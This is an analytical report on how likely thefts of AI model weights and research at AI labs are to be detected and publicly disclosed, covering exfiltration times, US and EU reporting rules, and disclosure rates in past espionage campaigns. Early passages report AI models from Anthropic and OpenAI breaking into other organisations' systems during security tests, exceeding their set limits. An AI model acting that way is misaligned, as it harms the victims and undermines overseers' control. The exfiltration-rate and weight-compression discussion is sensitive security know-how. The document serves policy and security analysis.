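Three victims are a very small sample. Even if half of all companies would normally notice such an intrusion, there is a one in eight chance that all three would miss it. Hugging Face doesn't belong in the same count, because it announced its break-in before OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. Anthropic's three cases are more useful evidence about detection because they came from the intruder's records, which included them whether or not the victims noticed.

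The intrusions also differed from espionage in ways that affect how likely a victim is to notice. Each of Anthropic's runs involved one model working for 10 to 34 hours, while a spy who stays for a year gives the victim many more chances to notice. According to Forlini, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it had far more evidence of an intrusion than Anthropic's victims did.

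A professional spy would have tried much harder to stay hidden than these AI models did. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson cite an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that OpenAI's agents did not operate stealthily and issued pointless or malformed commands. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told them that neither lab had initially detected the break-ins with its own systems, and called this negligence.

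That is a fair criticism of how the labs monitored their tests, but we can infer less from it about how they monitor their model weights. Anthropic ran these tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and a company would reasonably put its best monitoring elsewhere. Still, both labs missed an intrusion for a week or more, and in one case for months, even though they had transcripts of it, which an outside intruder would not have left.

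### How long a theft takes

An undetected intruder still has to get the data out. Limiting outbound transfer speed slows the theft of model weights far more than the theft of notes, because the weights are much larger.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 10 megabytes per second | At 100 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | About 28 hours | About 116 days |
| Research notes | 10 megabytes | 1 second | 100 seconds |

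At the faster rate, a thief could take the weights over a weekend. At the slower rate, the thief would have about 121 gigabytes after 14 days, Mandiant's median for all intrusions. That is an eighth of the model, and it probably wouldn't run without the rest. Taking the whole terabyte would require about 116 days, which is less than Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage. A BRICKSTORM intruder with 393 days could take it all at less than 30 kilobytes per second.

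The extra days help defenders only if somebody is watching. Suppose the security team has a 2 per cent chance of noticing the transfer on any given day. The chance of detection is then a little over 2 per cent over 28 hours and about 90 per cent over 116 days. This assumes that every day brings a fresh chance of detection, which is optimistic. If the data leaves through a router that nobody monitors, a longer transfer is no more likely to be noticed.

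A thief might also shrink the file by storing the model's weights less precisely. Miqu, the Mistral model that leaked in 2024, circulated in such a version. At the slower rate, a copy a quarter of the size would take 29 days to transfer instead of 116, but the thief would have to shrink it inside the lab's systems and would get a somewhat worse model.

Labs can do more than limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold weights, because those machines have little need to contact the outside world. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so data can leave only by approved routes. A thief would have to misuse one of those routes or change the settings, and the security team could notice either.

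None of this does much to protect algorithmic secrets. A lab would have to limit outgoing traffic to one byte per second, too slow even for email, to make stealing ten megabytes of notes take as long as stealing a terabyte of weights at 100 kilobytes per second. The notes are also stored separately from the weights, mostly on laptops and in shared documents used by researchers who need the internet for work, and a thief's ten-megabyte upload looks much like a researcher sending a slide deck.

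A lab is more likely to catch this kind of theft when someone opens the documents than when the documents leave the network. It can restrict who may read about a training method, record who does, and ask why an engineer on another project opened forty such files in one evening. The lab needs staff who will review the records and question colleagues, and many researchers would dislike these measures.

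## What companies must report, and what they may keep quiet

Whom an AI lab must tell about a confirmed breach depends mostly on what the intruder took. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant laws without AI research in mind.

### Personal data

Every US state requires companies to notify people whose personal data an intruder has obtained. These laws usually cover only a name together with a social security number, driver's licence number, bank details or medical information, or a username together with its password. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days to send these notices in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. They may take longer if the police ask them to wait or if they are still working out the extent of the breach. If a breach affects more than 500 Californians, the company must also send a sample notice to the state's attorney general,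 who publishes it.

These laws do not cover trade secrets, so a lab would owe nobody a notice if an intruder copied a training method, or even a model's weights, but no personal data. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it decided not to make the 2023 breach of its staff forum public. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, which is close to the legal test.

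A break-in at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much can fall outside the list. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, was looking for flaws under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's story, the agents reached meeting records, salary and job-offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced models. They also reached business contacts and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic said they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or its weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some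 of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

Cathedral told Anthropic about its findings in early October, according to the Russian edition of Inc., and Anthropic informed federal officials. The Post made the break-in public in late October. Business contacts and salaries are not normally on the states' lists, so Anthropic probably had no duty to announce anything. But staff conversations about unreleased models are an obvious place to look for algorithmic secrets.

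The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral, which sells security services to the US government and benefits if officials are alarmed, of exaggerating the national security implications. Anthropic also says that Cathedral didn't fully disclose what it had done inside the systems. If so, Anthropic had to work out some of what happened from its own logs, even though Cathedral had come forward.

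### California and New York

The California Legislature wrote *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, specifically for AI developers. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

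The definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, and copying or changing them, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The lab in the example could therefore discover that the intruder had copied its best model in full and not have to report it. The duty would arise if the theft later led to an injury and the lab learned of the connection. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition. Another part of the definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a model's help with a biological weapon. A spy service that kept its copy for study would probably never cause a reportable incident. The definition doesn't mention stolen research.

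The public doesn't see the reports that labs must file, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The state may pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but according to CalMatters (2025), those copies may omit details that companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated information". A company that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*, or about $1 million every quarter of an hour.

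Two other provisions make it somewhat harder to hide a theft. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow it. A lab can stay silent about stolen weights, but it takes a legal risk if it keeps assuring the public that its protections worked. SB 53 also protects employees who manage these risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It doesn't protect an employee who tells a journalist.

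New York nearly adopted a broader rule. Under an earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act, companies would have had to report theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them or their accidental release if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was injured. The governor then reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the compromise, which adopted much of California's wording and kept some of New York's provisions. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

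The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same condition about death or bodily injury, so a lab still doesn't have to report a theft of weights that causes neither. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, a much shorter deadline than California's, and a repeated violation can cost them $3 million. New York also exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and its own anonymised yearly summary starts in 2028.

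Anthropic has proposed dropping the injury condition. Its June policy framework recommends that developers report any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights to a federal agency within 15 days (Anthropic, 2026). The government would learn considerably more than it does under either state law, but the public would not, because Anthropic also wants the reports exempt from public records laws. The framework's definition of an incident excludes the theft of algorithmic secrets, although Anthropic wants labs to test how well they protect those secrets.

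### Europe and the federal government

The European Union has the reporting rule that best fits a theft of weights. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving its most capable models, including the copying of weights, within five days of learning of them, even if nobody has been hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents without undue delay.

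These reports go to the EU's AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, which have to protect trade secrets. A European official might therefore know about a theft at an American lab that neither the American public nor California's government had heard of.

A 2022 US law requires companies in critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The duty depends on a detailed rule, which CISA proposed in April 2024. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline to finalize the rule and moved its target to May 2026. The proposal covers most companies above a certain size in sectors that include information technology, so it would probably apply to the leading labs. It also counts a substantial loss of confidentiality as a serious incident, which could include the theft of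 model weights or research. But the 2022 law exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, so even under a final rule they would go to the government and not the public.

| What the intruder took | US state breach laws | California's and New York's AI laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' names and bank details | Notice to the customers, often published | No report | Perhaps a report; EU privacy law applies separately |
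| Notes on a training method | No notice | No report | Perhaps a confidential report, if the breach is serious |
| A model's weights, with nobody hurt | No notice | No report | A confidential report within five days |

### What changes when a lab sells shares

Publicly traded companies must tell investors some things that private companies can keep to themselves. In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, adopted a rule requiring publicly traded companies to announce material cybersecurity incidents within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule isn't limited to personal data, so the theft of model weights or training methods could qualify.

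The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it finds the intruder. It must decide "without unreasonable delay", which allows weeks of investigation. Materiality also depends on the company's size. A theft of research that would be a disaster for a start-up might make little difference to the finances of Google's parent company, although the SEC expects companies to consider more than the immediate cost.

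The US attorney general can postpone an announcement that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, the second up to another 30, and a third, in extraordinary circumstances, up to 60. After that, the company needs the SEC's permission to delay further.

F5, which makes equipment that large companies and governments use to manage network traffic, obtained such a delay in 2025. It learned on 9 August that a state-backed group had been in its systems for a long time. The intruders had taken part of the source code for its main product, along with information about flaws that F5 hadn't yet fixed. The Justice Department approved the delay on 12 September, and F5 told the public on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery. It released fixes the same day, and CISA ordered federal agencies to install them.

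F5's delayed announcement is a good case for temporary secrecy, because an earlier one would have told other hackers that valuable flaws existed while F5's customers could do little about them. It also shows that the US government can know about a serious theft of source code for weeks without the public noticing. Companies don't have to reveal that they have a delay, so outsiders can't count how many are in force. F5 eventually disclosed the theft because it was a public company with a legal duty to do so, but a private lab in the same position could have stayed silent.

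Anthropic has begun to leave that position. It confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and announced the submission that day. The public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. A company that wants to sell shares has to disclose the main risks to investors, and these take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

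Anthropic warned investors that state-backed hackers or insiders could access its models and other secrets, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. It added that someone might take a job there under a false identity, and that outsiders could pressure its employees to share information. It also wrote that it had delayed training a new model so that it could strengthen its defences against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. This is apparently the delay that the company's spokesperson described to reporters in December, more than a month after investors heard of it.

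News outlets reporting on the filing highlighted the past incidents in which Anthropic's own models got into other organisations' systems. NDTV called them previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had announced three of the four in July. Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* notes that the Post published its story about Cathedral only hours after the filing.

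Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out something material, so it is risky for a company to describe a breach as a mere possibility after one has happened. In October 2024, the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for calling the risk of intrusions hypothetical in its reports to investors, although it knew of two in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. The case suggests that a listed lab would find it harder to hide a serious breach than a private one would, although Unisys was itself listed and still tried.

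### The case for silence

A lab may have good reason to keep a break-in quiet for a while. An intruder who reads about the discovery can delete logs, install new backdoors and copy whatever they can still reach. Security teams often watch an intruder for days or weeks until they have identified every account and machine involved, then cut off all access at once.

Investigators may also ask a company to delay disclosure. In Linwei Ding's case at Google, the public learned of the theft only when prosecutors announced the charges in March 2024, about two months after the FBI's search. An earlier announcement by Google could have warned Ding, who was ready to leave for Beijing, and perhaps anyone helping him.

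Attackers may still be able to use the same flaws at other companies. Cathedral did not name the business software it had exploited, and it told the makers about the flaws. Early announcements can also need correcting, as Microsoft's first notice about the Russian break-in did.

These are reasons to delay an announcement or leave out technical details. They get weaker once the intruder is gone, the flaw is fixed and the police have finished, and none of them explains a silence of more than a year. A company that still says nothing is probably protecting its own interests, which may be ordinary ones. Lawsuits may follow an announcement, as they did at Mercor. Customers may leave, investors may pay less for shares, and competitors learn that somebody may be selling the lab's secrets. The benefits go mostly to others, such as a rival lab that could search its own systems for the same intruder.

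Labs are more willing to disclose incidents in which they look like the defender. Anthropic has published three reports since March 2025 on criminals and state-backed groups that misused its models, explaining that "we have a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. The reports are useful to other developers, and they mostly describe misuse that Anthropic caught.

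As a compromise, labs could report breaches to the government confidentially. Officials could then warn other labs and look for the same attackers elsewhere, while the victim would avoid most of the lawsuits and publicity. Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a US agency go further by regularly interviewing employees of leading labs, staffing a hotline for AI emergencies, and placing inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. An inspector might learn of a theft that the lab would rather not report. Officials would still decide what the public learns, and they have their own reasons for secrecy, especially if they want to watch the thief.

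### Evidence that companies hold back

Researchers can't count breaches that nobody ever revealed, but they can study those that companies concealed and outsiders later exposed. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), by the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, compared attacks that American listed companies announced themselves with attacks that they withheld until somebody else discovered them. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month when a company announced an attack, and by about 3.6 per cent in the month when outsiders exposed a withheld one.

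Amir, Levi and Livne conclude that managers tend to announce milder attacks and withhold more serious ones. They estimate from the two price reactions that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40 per cent chance that one has happened. If that is right, many companies disclose largely because they expect the news to come out anyway.

The larger fall could have other explanations. Investors may be punishing the concealment as well as the attack, and outsiders may be more likely to expose serious attacks than trivial ones.

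Under either reading, a company could be tempted to stay silent. If the whole difference is a punishment for concealment, the same attack lowers the share price by 0.7 per cent when the company announces it and by 3.6 per cent when the company is caught hiding it. Silence then leads to a smaller fall on average if the chance of exposure is below 0.7/3.6, or about 19 per cent. If the withheld attacks are simply worse and investors don't punish concealment at all, silence leads to a smaller fall on average unless exposure is certain. This counts only the share price, not fines, lawsuits or managers' consciences. A stolen training method may well have less than a 19 per cent chance of exposure, since no customer would notice the loss.

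The study covers a period before the SEC's 2023 rule, and listed companies may have become more open since. Private labs have no daily share price, but they raise money from investors who would want to know about a theft, so they face some of the same temptation to keep quiet about one.

In early 2013 a skilled hacking group got into the database where Microsoft tracked flaws in its software, including serious, unfixed ones in Windows. The hackers could have used that list to break into computers around the world. That February, Microsoft published a short statement about malware on a small number of its computers. It said it had no evidence that the incident affected customer data, but didn't mention the database. Reuters reported the break-in in October 2017, more than four and a half years later, based on interviews with five former employees.

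According to the former employees, Microsoft fixed the flaws within months and checked whether hackers had used them in other attacks. It found no evidence that they had, though some of the former employees thought there was too little data to be sure. Everything in Microsoft's statement may have been true, but a reader in 2013 would have taken it for a full account of a minor incident. A short notice from an AI lab today could leave out just as much.

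Uber hid a breach that state laws clearly required it to report. In autumn 2016 two hackers copied data on 57 million users and drivers, including the licence numbers of about 600,000 American drivers, which those laws cover. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The public found out in November 2017, after a new chief executive took over. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

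The penalties came only because Uber's new management decided to reveal the secret. AI labs run similar bounty programmes, which they could also use to hide a breach. Hacktron and Cathedral got into OpenAI and Anthropic under such programmes and then told others about it. But a company could pay an intruder who was willing to stay quiet for a report and a promise of silence, and record the payment as routine testing.

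### What a member of Congress could not obtain

A member of Congress has had trouble getting answers even about incidents that a lab had announced. Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Anthropic on 10 August 2026 about the three break-ins by its models during security tests. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but in a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had withheld the logs he had asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions.

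Some of these questions concerned the three incidents, and others concerned what Anthropic doesn't publish. Casar wanted to know how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside the limits set for it, and whether Anthropic had told the government, the people affected or the public. He also asked for the company's internal rules on when staff must tell its leadership about an incident and when the company must tell anyone else. Without those rules, outsiders can't tell whether a lab that reports nothing found nothing or found something it considered too minor to mention.

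Anthropic may have had sound reasons to withhold the logs, which could contain the victims' data and working methods of attack. It had also agreed to an independent review by METR. But Casar pointed out that nobody outside the company could test its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. He asked for full answers by 15 September, but he could not enforce the deadline because a single member of Congress cannot issue a subpoena. He knew to write, and could ask specific questions, only because Anthropic had already announced the incidents.

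## How many victims of exposed spying campaigns ever said so

Casar could question Anthropic only about break-ins that the company had already announced. To find out how many victims announce nothing, researchers need a count that doesn't depend on what the victims say. Exposed spying campaigns sometimes provide one, because investigators who get into a hacker's server or trace the same malware from company to company end up with a list of victims. Anyone can then compare the number of victims on the list with the number publicly named.

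The comparison gives a rough estimate of s, the share of detected compromises that the public hears about, in the formula N × d × s. The estimate is rough because some victims on such lists never knew that anyone had broken in. It also depends on whether the count includes companies that only confirmed a story after a reporter called, or just those that came forward on their own.

### Operation Aurora

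In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China on its corporate network, in which intruders stole intellectual property. Google disclosed the attack on 12 January in *A new approach to China* (2010), adding that at least twenty other large companies had been "similarly targeted". The operation became known as Aurora. Google was notifying the other companies, so most of them presumably knew within weeks. That makes Aurora an unusually good test of whether victims who know of a breach will talk about it.

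Few victims said so. Claburn (2010), in *Other Targets In Google Cyber Attack Surface*, put the number of other companies targeted in the attack on Google at 33. Adobe acknowledged the attack on the same day as Google, and by 15 January the web host Rackspace, the security company Symantec and the network equipment maker Juniper had too. The Washington Post named Dow Chemical and Northrop Grumman as targets, and other reports named Yahoo. Northrop Grumman declined to comment, and Dow Chemical and Yahoo did not respond. Three weeks after Google's announcement, a report by the journalist Kim Zetter still described the roughly 34 breached companies as "mostly undisclosed", according to Dissent (2010), in *Report Details Hacks Targeting Google, Others*.

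Counting Google, five of 34 companies had come forward, or 15 per cent. Google's January announcement gives "at least twenty" other companies, and if there were exactly twenty, the share is five of 21, or 24 per cent. One press account attributes to Google an estimate of about 200 victims, which would lower the share to 2.5 per cent. That figure is probably a mistake or refers to a wider set of attacks, because Google's update in March, Google (2010), still gives only "more than twenty".

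Two more victims were named a year later, when the hacktivist group Anonymous stole and published the emails of HBGary, a security firm that investigated break-ins for large companies. The emails identified the bank Morgan Stanley and the chemical company DuPont, which had hired HBGary, as victims of the same hackers. DuPont had found spyware on computers its staff had left in a hotel safe during a business trip to China, and in December 2010 the FBI told it about another attack. According to eWeek's *HBGary E-mail Says DuPont Hit by China’s Operation Aurora Attack* (2011), executives at the affected companies feared that investors and regulators would ask what the hackers had stolen. Each company decided not to disclose its breach, so the public learned about DuPont only from the stolen emails.

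Google also had a reason to speak that the others lacked, since it used the announcement to explain why it would stop censoring its search results in China. It called sharing the information an "unusual step". A company with no such decision to explain might have stayed as quiet as Dow.

### APT1 and Shady RAT

Security companies have published longer lists of victims but named almost none of them. Mandiant's *APT1* (February 2013) described a Chinese group that Mandiant believed to be Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant had seen the group break into 141 organisations since 2006 and considered this a minimum. In the 91 organisations where Mandiant could date the group's access, it lasted 356 days on average and four years and ten months in one case. The group stole 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months.

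Much of this evidence came from Mandiant's work for the victims, so many of them must have known about the intrusions. But Mandiant traditionally did not disclose such findings, and it published the group's methods without listing the victims.

Fifteen months later the U.S. Department of Justice charged five officers of the same unit and named six victims: Westinghouse, SolarWorld, U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and the steelworkers' union. The indictment alleges that the hackers took at least 2,907 emails from Alcoa in 2008, including messages between senior managers about a planned acquisition. It also alleges that they took the usernames and passwords of at least 7,000 Allegheny employees, nearly the whole workforce.

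Alcoa, Allegheny and U.S. Steel were all listed companies, and none had reported these thefts to investors, according to Claims Journal (2014). Allegheny and Alcoa replied that the thefts were not "material". Alcoa also pointed to its annual filing for 2013, where it acknowledged past breaches "in which information was taken". An investor reading that sentence would not have learned that the hackers were Chinese or had read the managers' emails about a deal.

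Neither Mandiant nor the prosecutors said whether these six were among the 141. If all six were, 4 per cent of the victims had been publicly named, all of them by prosecutors.

The security company McAfee discovered an earlier campaign by gaining access to a server that the intruders used to control infected computers, with logs going back to mid-2006. Alperovitch named the campaign Operation Shady RAT and listed 72 victims in *Revealed*, his 2011 report for McAfee. Two of the entries are offices of the same American news organisation, so the list covers 71 organisations. Many more victims appeared in the logs, but he could not identify them. The longest intrusion, at the Olympic committee of an Asian country, lasted on and off for 28 months.

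Alperovitch named only four victims: the United Nations, the secretariat of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the World Anti-Doping Agency and the International Olympic Committee (IOC). The IOC replied that it was "unaware of the alleged attempt" and that McAfee had provided no evidence, according to Infobae's *IOC Unaware of Olympic Hacks* (2021). The IOC may well have been telling the truth, because the intrusion began in November 2007 and lasted less than a month, according to McAfee's log. Its staff could have missed the intruder, or deleted some malware without investigating what it had done.

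Alperovitch thought most victims had since removed the infections, but he could not tell whether they had understood how serious the intrusions were. Shady RAT is poor evidence about victims' willingness to speak, because a victim that never noticed an intrusion could not have disclosed it. It is better evidence of how little outsiders would have known without the server. At least 71 organisations had intruders, and a newspaper reader in 2010 could not have connected them.

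He drew a much broader conclusion, dividing the world's 2,000 largest companies into those that know they have been compromised and those that don't yet know. No company could disprove this, because one that searched and found nothing would be put in the second group. McAfee also sold protection against such attacks. The evidence for the 71 victims is solid, but his claim about everybody else is a guess.

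### Cloud Hopper

A Chinese group known as APT10 broke into companies that run other businesses' computers, stole administrators' passwords, and used them to get into the clients' networks. Investigators at the accounting firm PwC noticed the campaign, which researchers called Cloud Hopper, in early 2016 during a routine audit of a consulting company.

When American prosecutors charged two alleged members of the group in December 2018, they did not name any victim company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* lists 14 client companies by sector, such as "a mining company". It also describes an earlier campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, but names only government bodies, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

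*Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), a Reuters investigation based on interviews with 30 people and hundreds of pages of documents, named eight providers and seven of their clients as victims. One of the 15, the travel reservation company Sabre, had announced an incident in 2015 without naming the provider whose servers were involved. Two more acknowledged the attack when Reuters asked. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the provider at the centre of the story, said it had worked to mitigate the attack, and the Swedish manufacturer SKF confirmed a breach but said it had found no access to commercially sensitive information.

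Of the 15 companies, one (7 per cent) had said it was a victim before reporters got involved, and the total rose to three (20 per cent) afterwards. A generous count would add IBM, DXC and Ericsson, whose statements neither confirm nor deny a breach by this group, for a total of six (40 per cent). Huntington Ingalls, which builds nuclear submarines for the US Navy, said it was confident that nobody had breached its data through HPE or DXC. The rest declined to comment or did not address the attacks.

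A later Wall Street Journal investigation found at least a dozen compromised providers and hundreds of firms that had relationships with them. Fox Business' *Major US companies breached, robbed, and spied on by Chinese hackers*, which reprints the investigation, includes replies from several of those firms. HPE told American Airlines about an incident in 2015, but the airline found no evidence that anyone had got into its own systems. The hundreds of firms can't be used to calculate the share of victims that disclosed a breach, because a client of a compromised provider is only a possible victim.

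Clients stayed silent partly out of embarrassment and partly because some had not been told the full story by their provider. Former HPE employees told Reuters that managers cautioned them against telling Sabre everything. "Limiting knowledge to the customer was key," one said. The US Department of Homeland Security asked providers to warn their clients, but an official admitted that "we can't force their hand". HPE itself didn't always know what was happening. According to people familiar with the matter, the hackers got into its incident response team, watched the clean-up, and then returned to the systems it had just cleaned. HPE says it cooperated fully with the authorities.

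Leading AI labs also run their models on other companies' clouds. If an intruder got in through one of those clouds, the provider might be the only one with the evidence, and the lab could truthfully report that it knew of no breach.

### SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon

A victim's own announcement also exposed the SolarWinds campaign. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had stolen its testing tools. Its investigators traced the intrusion to a tampered update of SolarWinds' network-management software. Russian intelligence had used the update to get into companies and US government agencies. Microsoft and several other technology companies then acknowledged that they had received the update too.

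Some of the companies' statements were misleading. Unisys called such risks hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions that were part of this campaign, and the SEC fined three other companies over what they had told investors about it. A count of the companies that said something would not distinguish these four from FireEye.

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, broke into several American telephone and internet companies. The Wall Street Journal reported this in autumn 2024. AT&T and Verizon acknowledged it at the end of December, by which time they said their networks were clear. Nobody has published a full list of either campaign's victims, so the share that disclosed a breach can't be calculated reliably.

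### Military suppliers

One might expect military contractors to report break-ins more often, at least to the military. The US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment around the world, relies on private airlines and shipping companies for much of that work. In 2013 a Senate committee began examining how often the command learned of break-ins at these companies.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* found at least 20 successful intrusions in about a year and attributed all of them to China. The command knew of two, though one passage of the report gives the number as one. The count of 20 is of intrusions, and the number of companies was smaller. According to the committee's summary, *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, 11 of the intrusions were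 found through a survey of contractors and nine in FBI and Defense Department records.

The survey asked companies directly about intrusions. Of 11 contractors, eight were not aware of any during the first half of 2013. The other three had found 32, including 11 by sophisticated groups of the kind that governments usually back. The command had heard about one of those 11. More than 80 companies had contracts that required them to report certain intrusions, and between 2010 and August 2013 the command received two reports.

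Much of this resulted from confusion rather than concealment. The contract clause covered only intrusions into systems that held military data at the time, and none of the contractors that discussed it with the committee interpreted it as the command did. The FBI often knew that a company had been hacked but not that it worked for the command. The command did not send the FBI a list of its contractors until 30 January 2014, when the inquiry was nearly finished.

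The public learned even less. The Associated Press (2014) could report only that the hackers had broken into "unspecified contractors".

Thefts of weapons designs have also become public indirectly. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing current and former officials, that intruders had copied design data for the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, disputed the account. In May 2013 Bloomberg reported that Chinese military hackers had broken into almost every part of the American operations of QinetiQ, a defence contractor, and put its work on drones, satellites and military robots at risk.

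QinetiQ may have been one victim of a wider effort. Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* quotes a list of security breaches according to which Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs. The figure is second-hand and includes an unknown number of companies that kept the hackers out, so it can't be used as the total number of victims when calculating what share of them disclosed a breach.

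### Two government totals

The US government's own counts are much larger. In March 2014, the White House told industry executives that federal agents had notified more than 3,000 American companies in 2013 that they had been hacked. The FBI made about 2,000 of those notifications, according to Brookings' *What Federal Cyber Breach Notifications Really Mean for Business*, though it is often credited with all of them. Other agencies, including the Secret Service, made the rest.

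An agent would typically visit the company's security team, show identification, and present copies of the company's stolen data. The staff were usually shocked. The public still does not know which companies most of the 3,000 were, but spies were responsible for only some of the cases. The Press Herald reports that the victims ranged from local banks to defence contractors and included the retailer Target, from which criminals stole tens of millions of customers' card details. Target had a legal duty to tell its customers, while a company that lost only blueprints generally did not.

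The other total comes from a leaked map that the National Security Agency (NSA) prepared in February 2014 and NBC News published in July 2015. It shows more than 600 successful Chinese attacks on American companies and government bodies over five years. Matthews (2015), in *This map shows China’s cyber invasion of the U.S. is well underway*, explains that each dot stands for one attack, so a company hacked three times may have three dots. The Washington Times (2015) counts nearly 700 on the same map. Stolen material included specifications for hybrid cars and formulas for medicines. California had the most attacks, and the map marked Silicon Valley as one of the places hit.

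The map shows that the government knew of hundreds of successful thefts it had not announced. The map doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check which victims had publicly disclosed the thefts or which ones the NSA had contacted.

### The shares

The table separates organisations that came forward from those that others named. "None known" means no victim publicly linked itself to the campaign before someone else made the link, as far as the published accounts show.

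| Campaign or total | How it came to light | Count | Came forward themselves | Named by somebody else | Share that came forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009 | Google announced its own breach | 34 companies | 5 | At least 5 | 15%, or 24% on Google's lower count |
| APT1, from 2006 | Mandiant's investigations | 141 organisations | None known | At most 6 | Close to zero, but uncertain |
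| Shady RAT, from 2006 | Logs on the intruders' server | 71 organisations | None known | 4 | Close to zero, but many may not have known |
| Cloud Hopper, from 2014 | Investigators, prosecutors, then reporters | 15 named by Reuters | 1 | 14 | 7%, or 20% once reporters had asked |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | FireEye announced its own breach | No full public list | FireEye, Microsoft and others | Several | Not calculable |
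| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Press reports | No full public list | None known | AT&T, Verizon and others | Not calculable |
| Transportation Command, 2012–13 | Senate inquiry | At least 20 intrusions | The command knew of 2 | None | 10%, for reports to the command only |
| F-35 design data, 2009 | Press report | No count | None known | Lockheed Martin, which disputed it | Not calculable |
| Drone makers, 2011–13 | Press reports | More than 100 companies targeted | None known | Perhaps QinetiQ | Not calculable |
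| Federal notifications, 2013 | White House briefing | More than 3,000 companies | Unknown | Few | Not calculable |
| NSA map, 2014 | Leak to NBC News | More than 600 attacks | Unknown | None | Not calculable |

In the four campaigns that have a count of organisations, six of the 261 victims came forward, or about 2 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because most of the 261 come from APT1 and Shady RAT, where the victims' names are missing and some victims didn't know they had been spied on. Most victims in Aurora and the survey of military contractors did know, so their rates of 15 per cent and 9 per cent are better guides.

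A reasonable estimate is that about 10 per cent of organisations that discover a state-backed spy disclose it before anyone else does. The evidence fits anything from 2 to 25 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below the illustrative 40 per cent used in the formula at the start.

### What distorts the ratio

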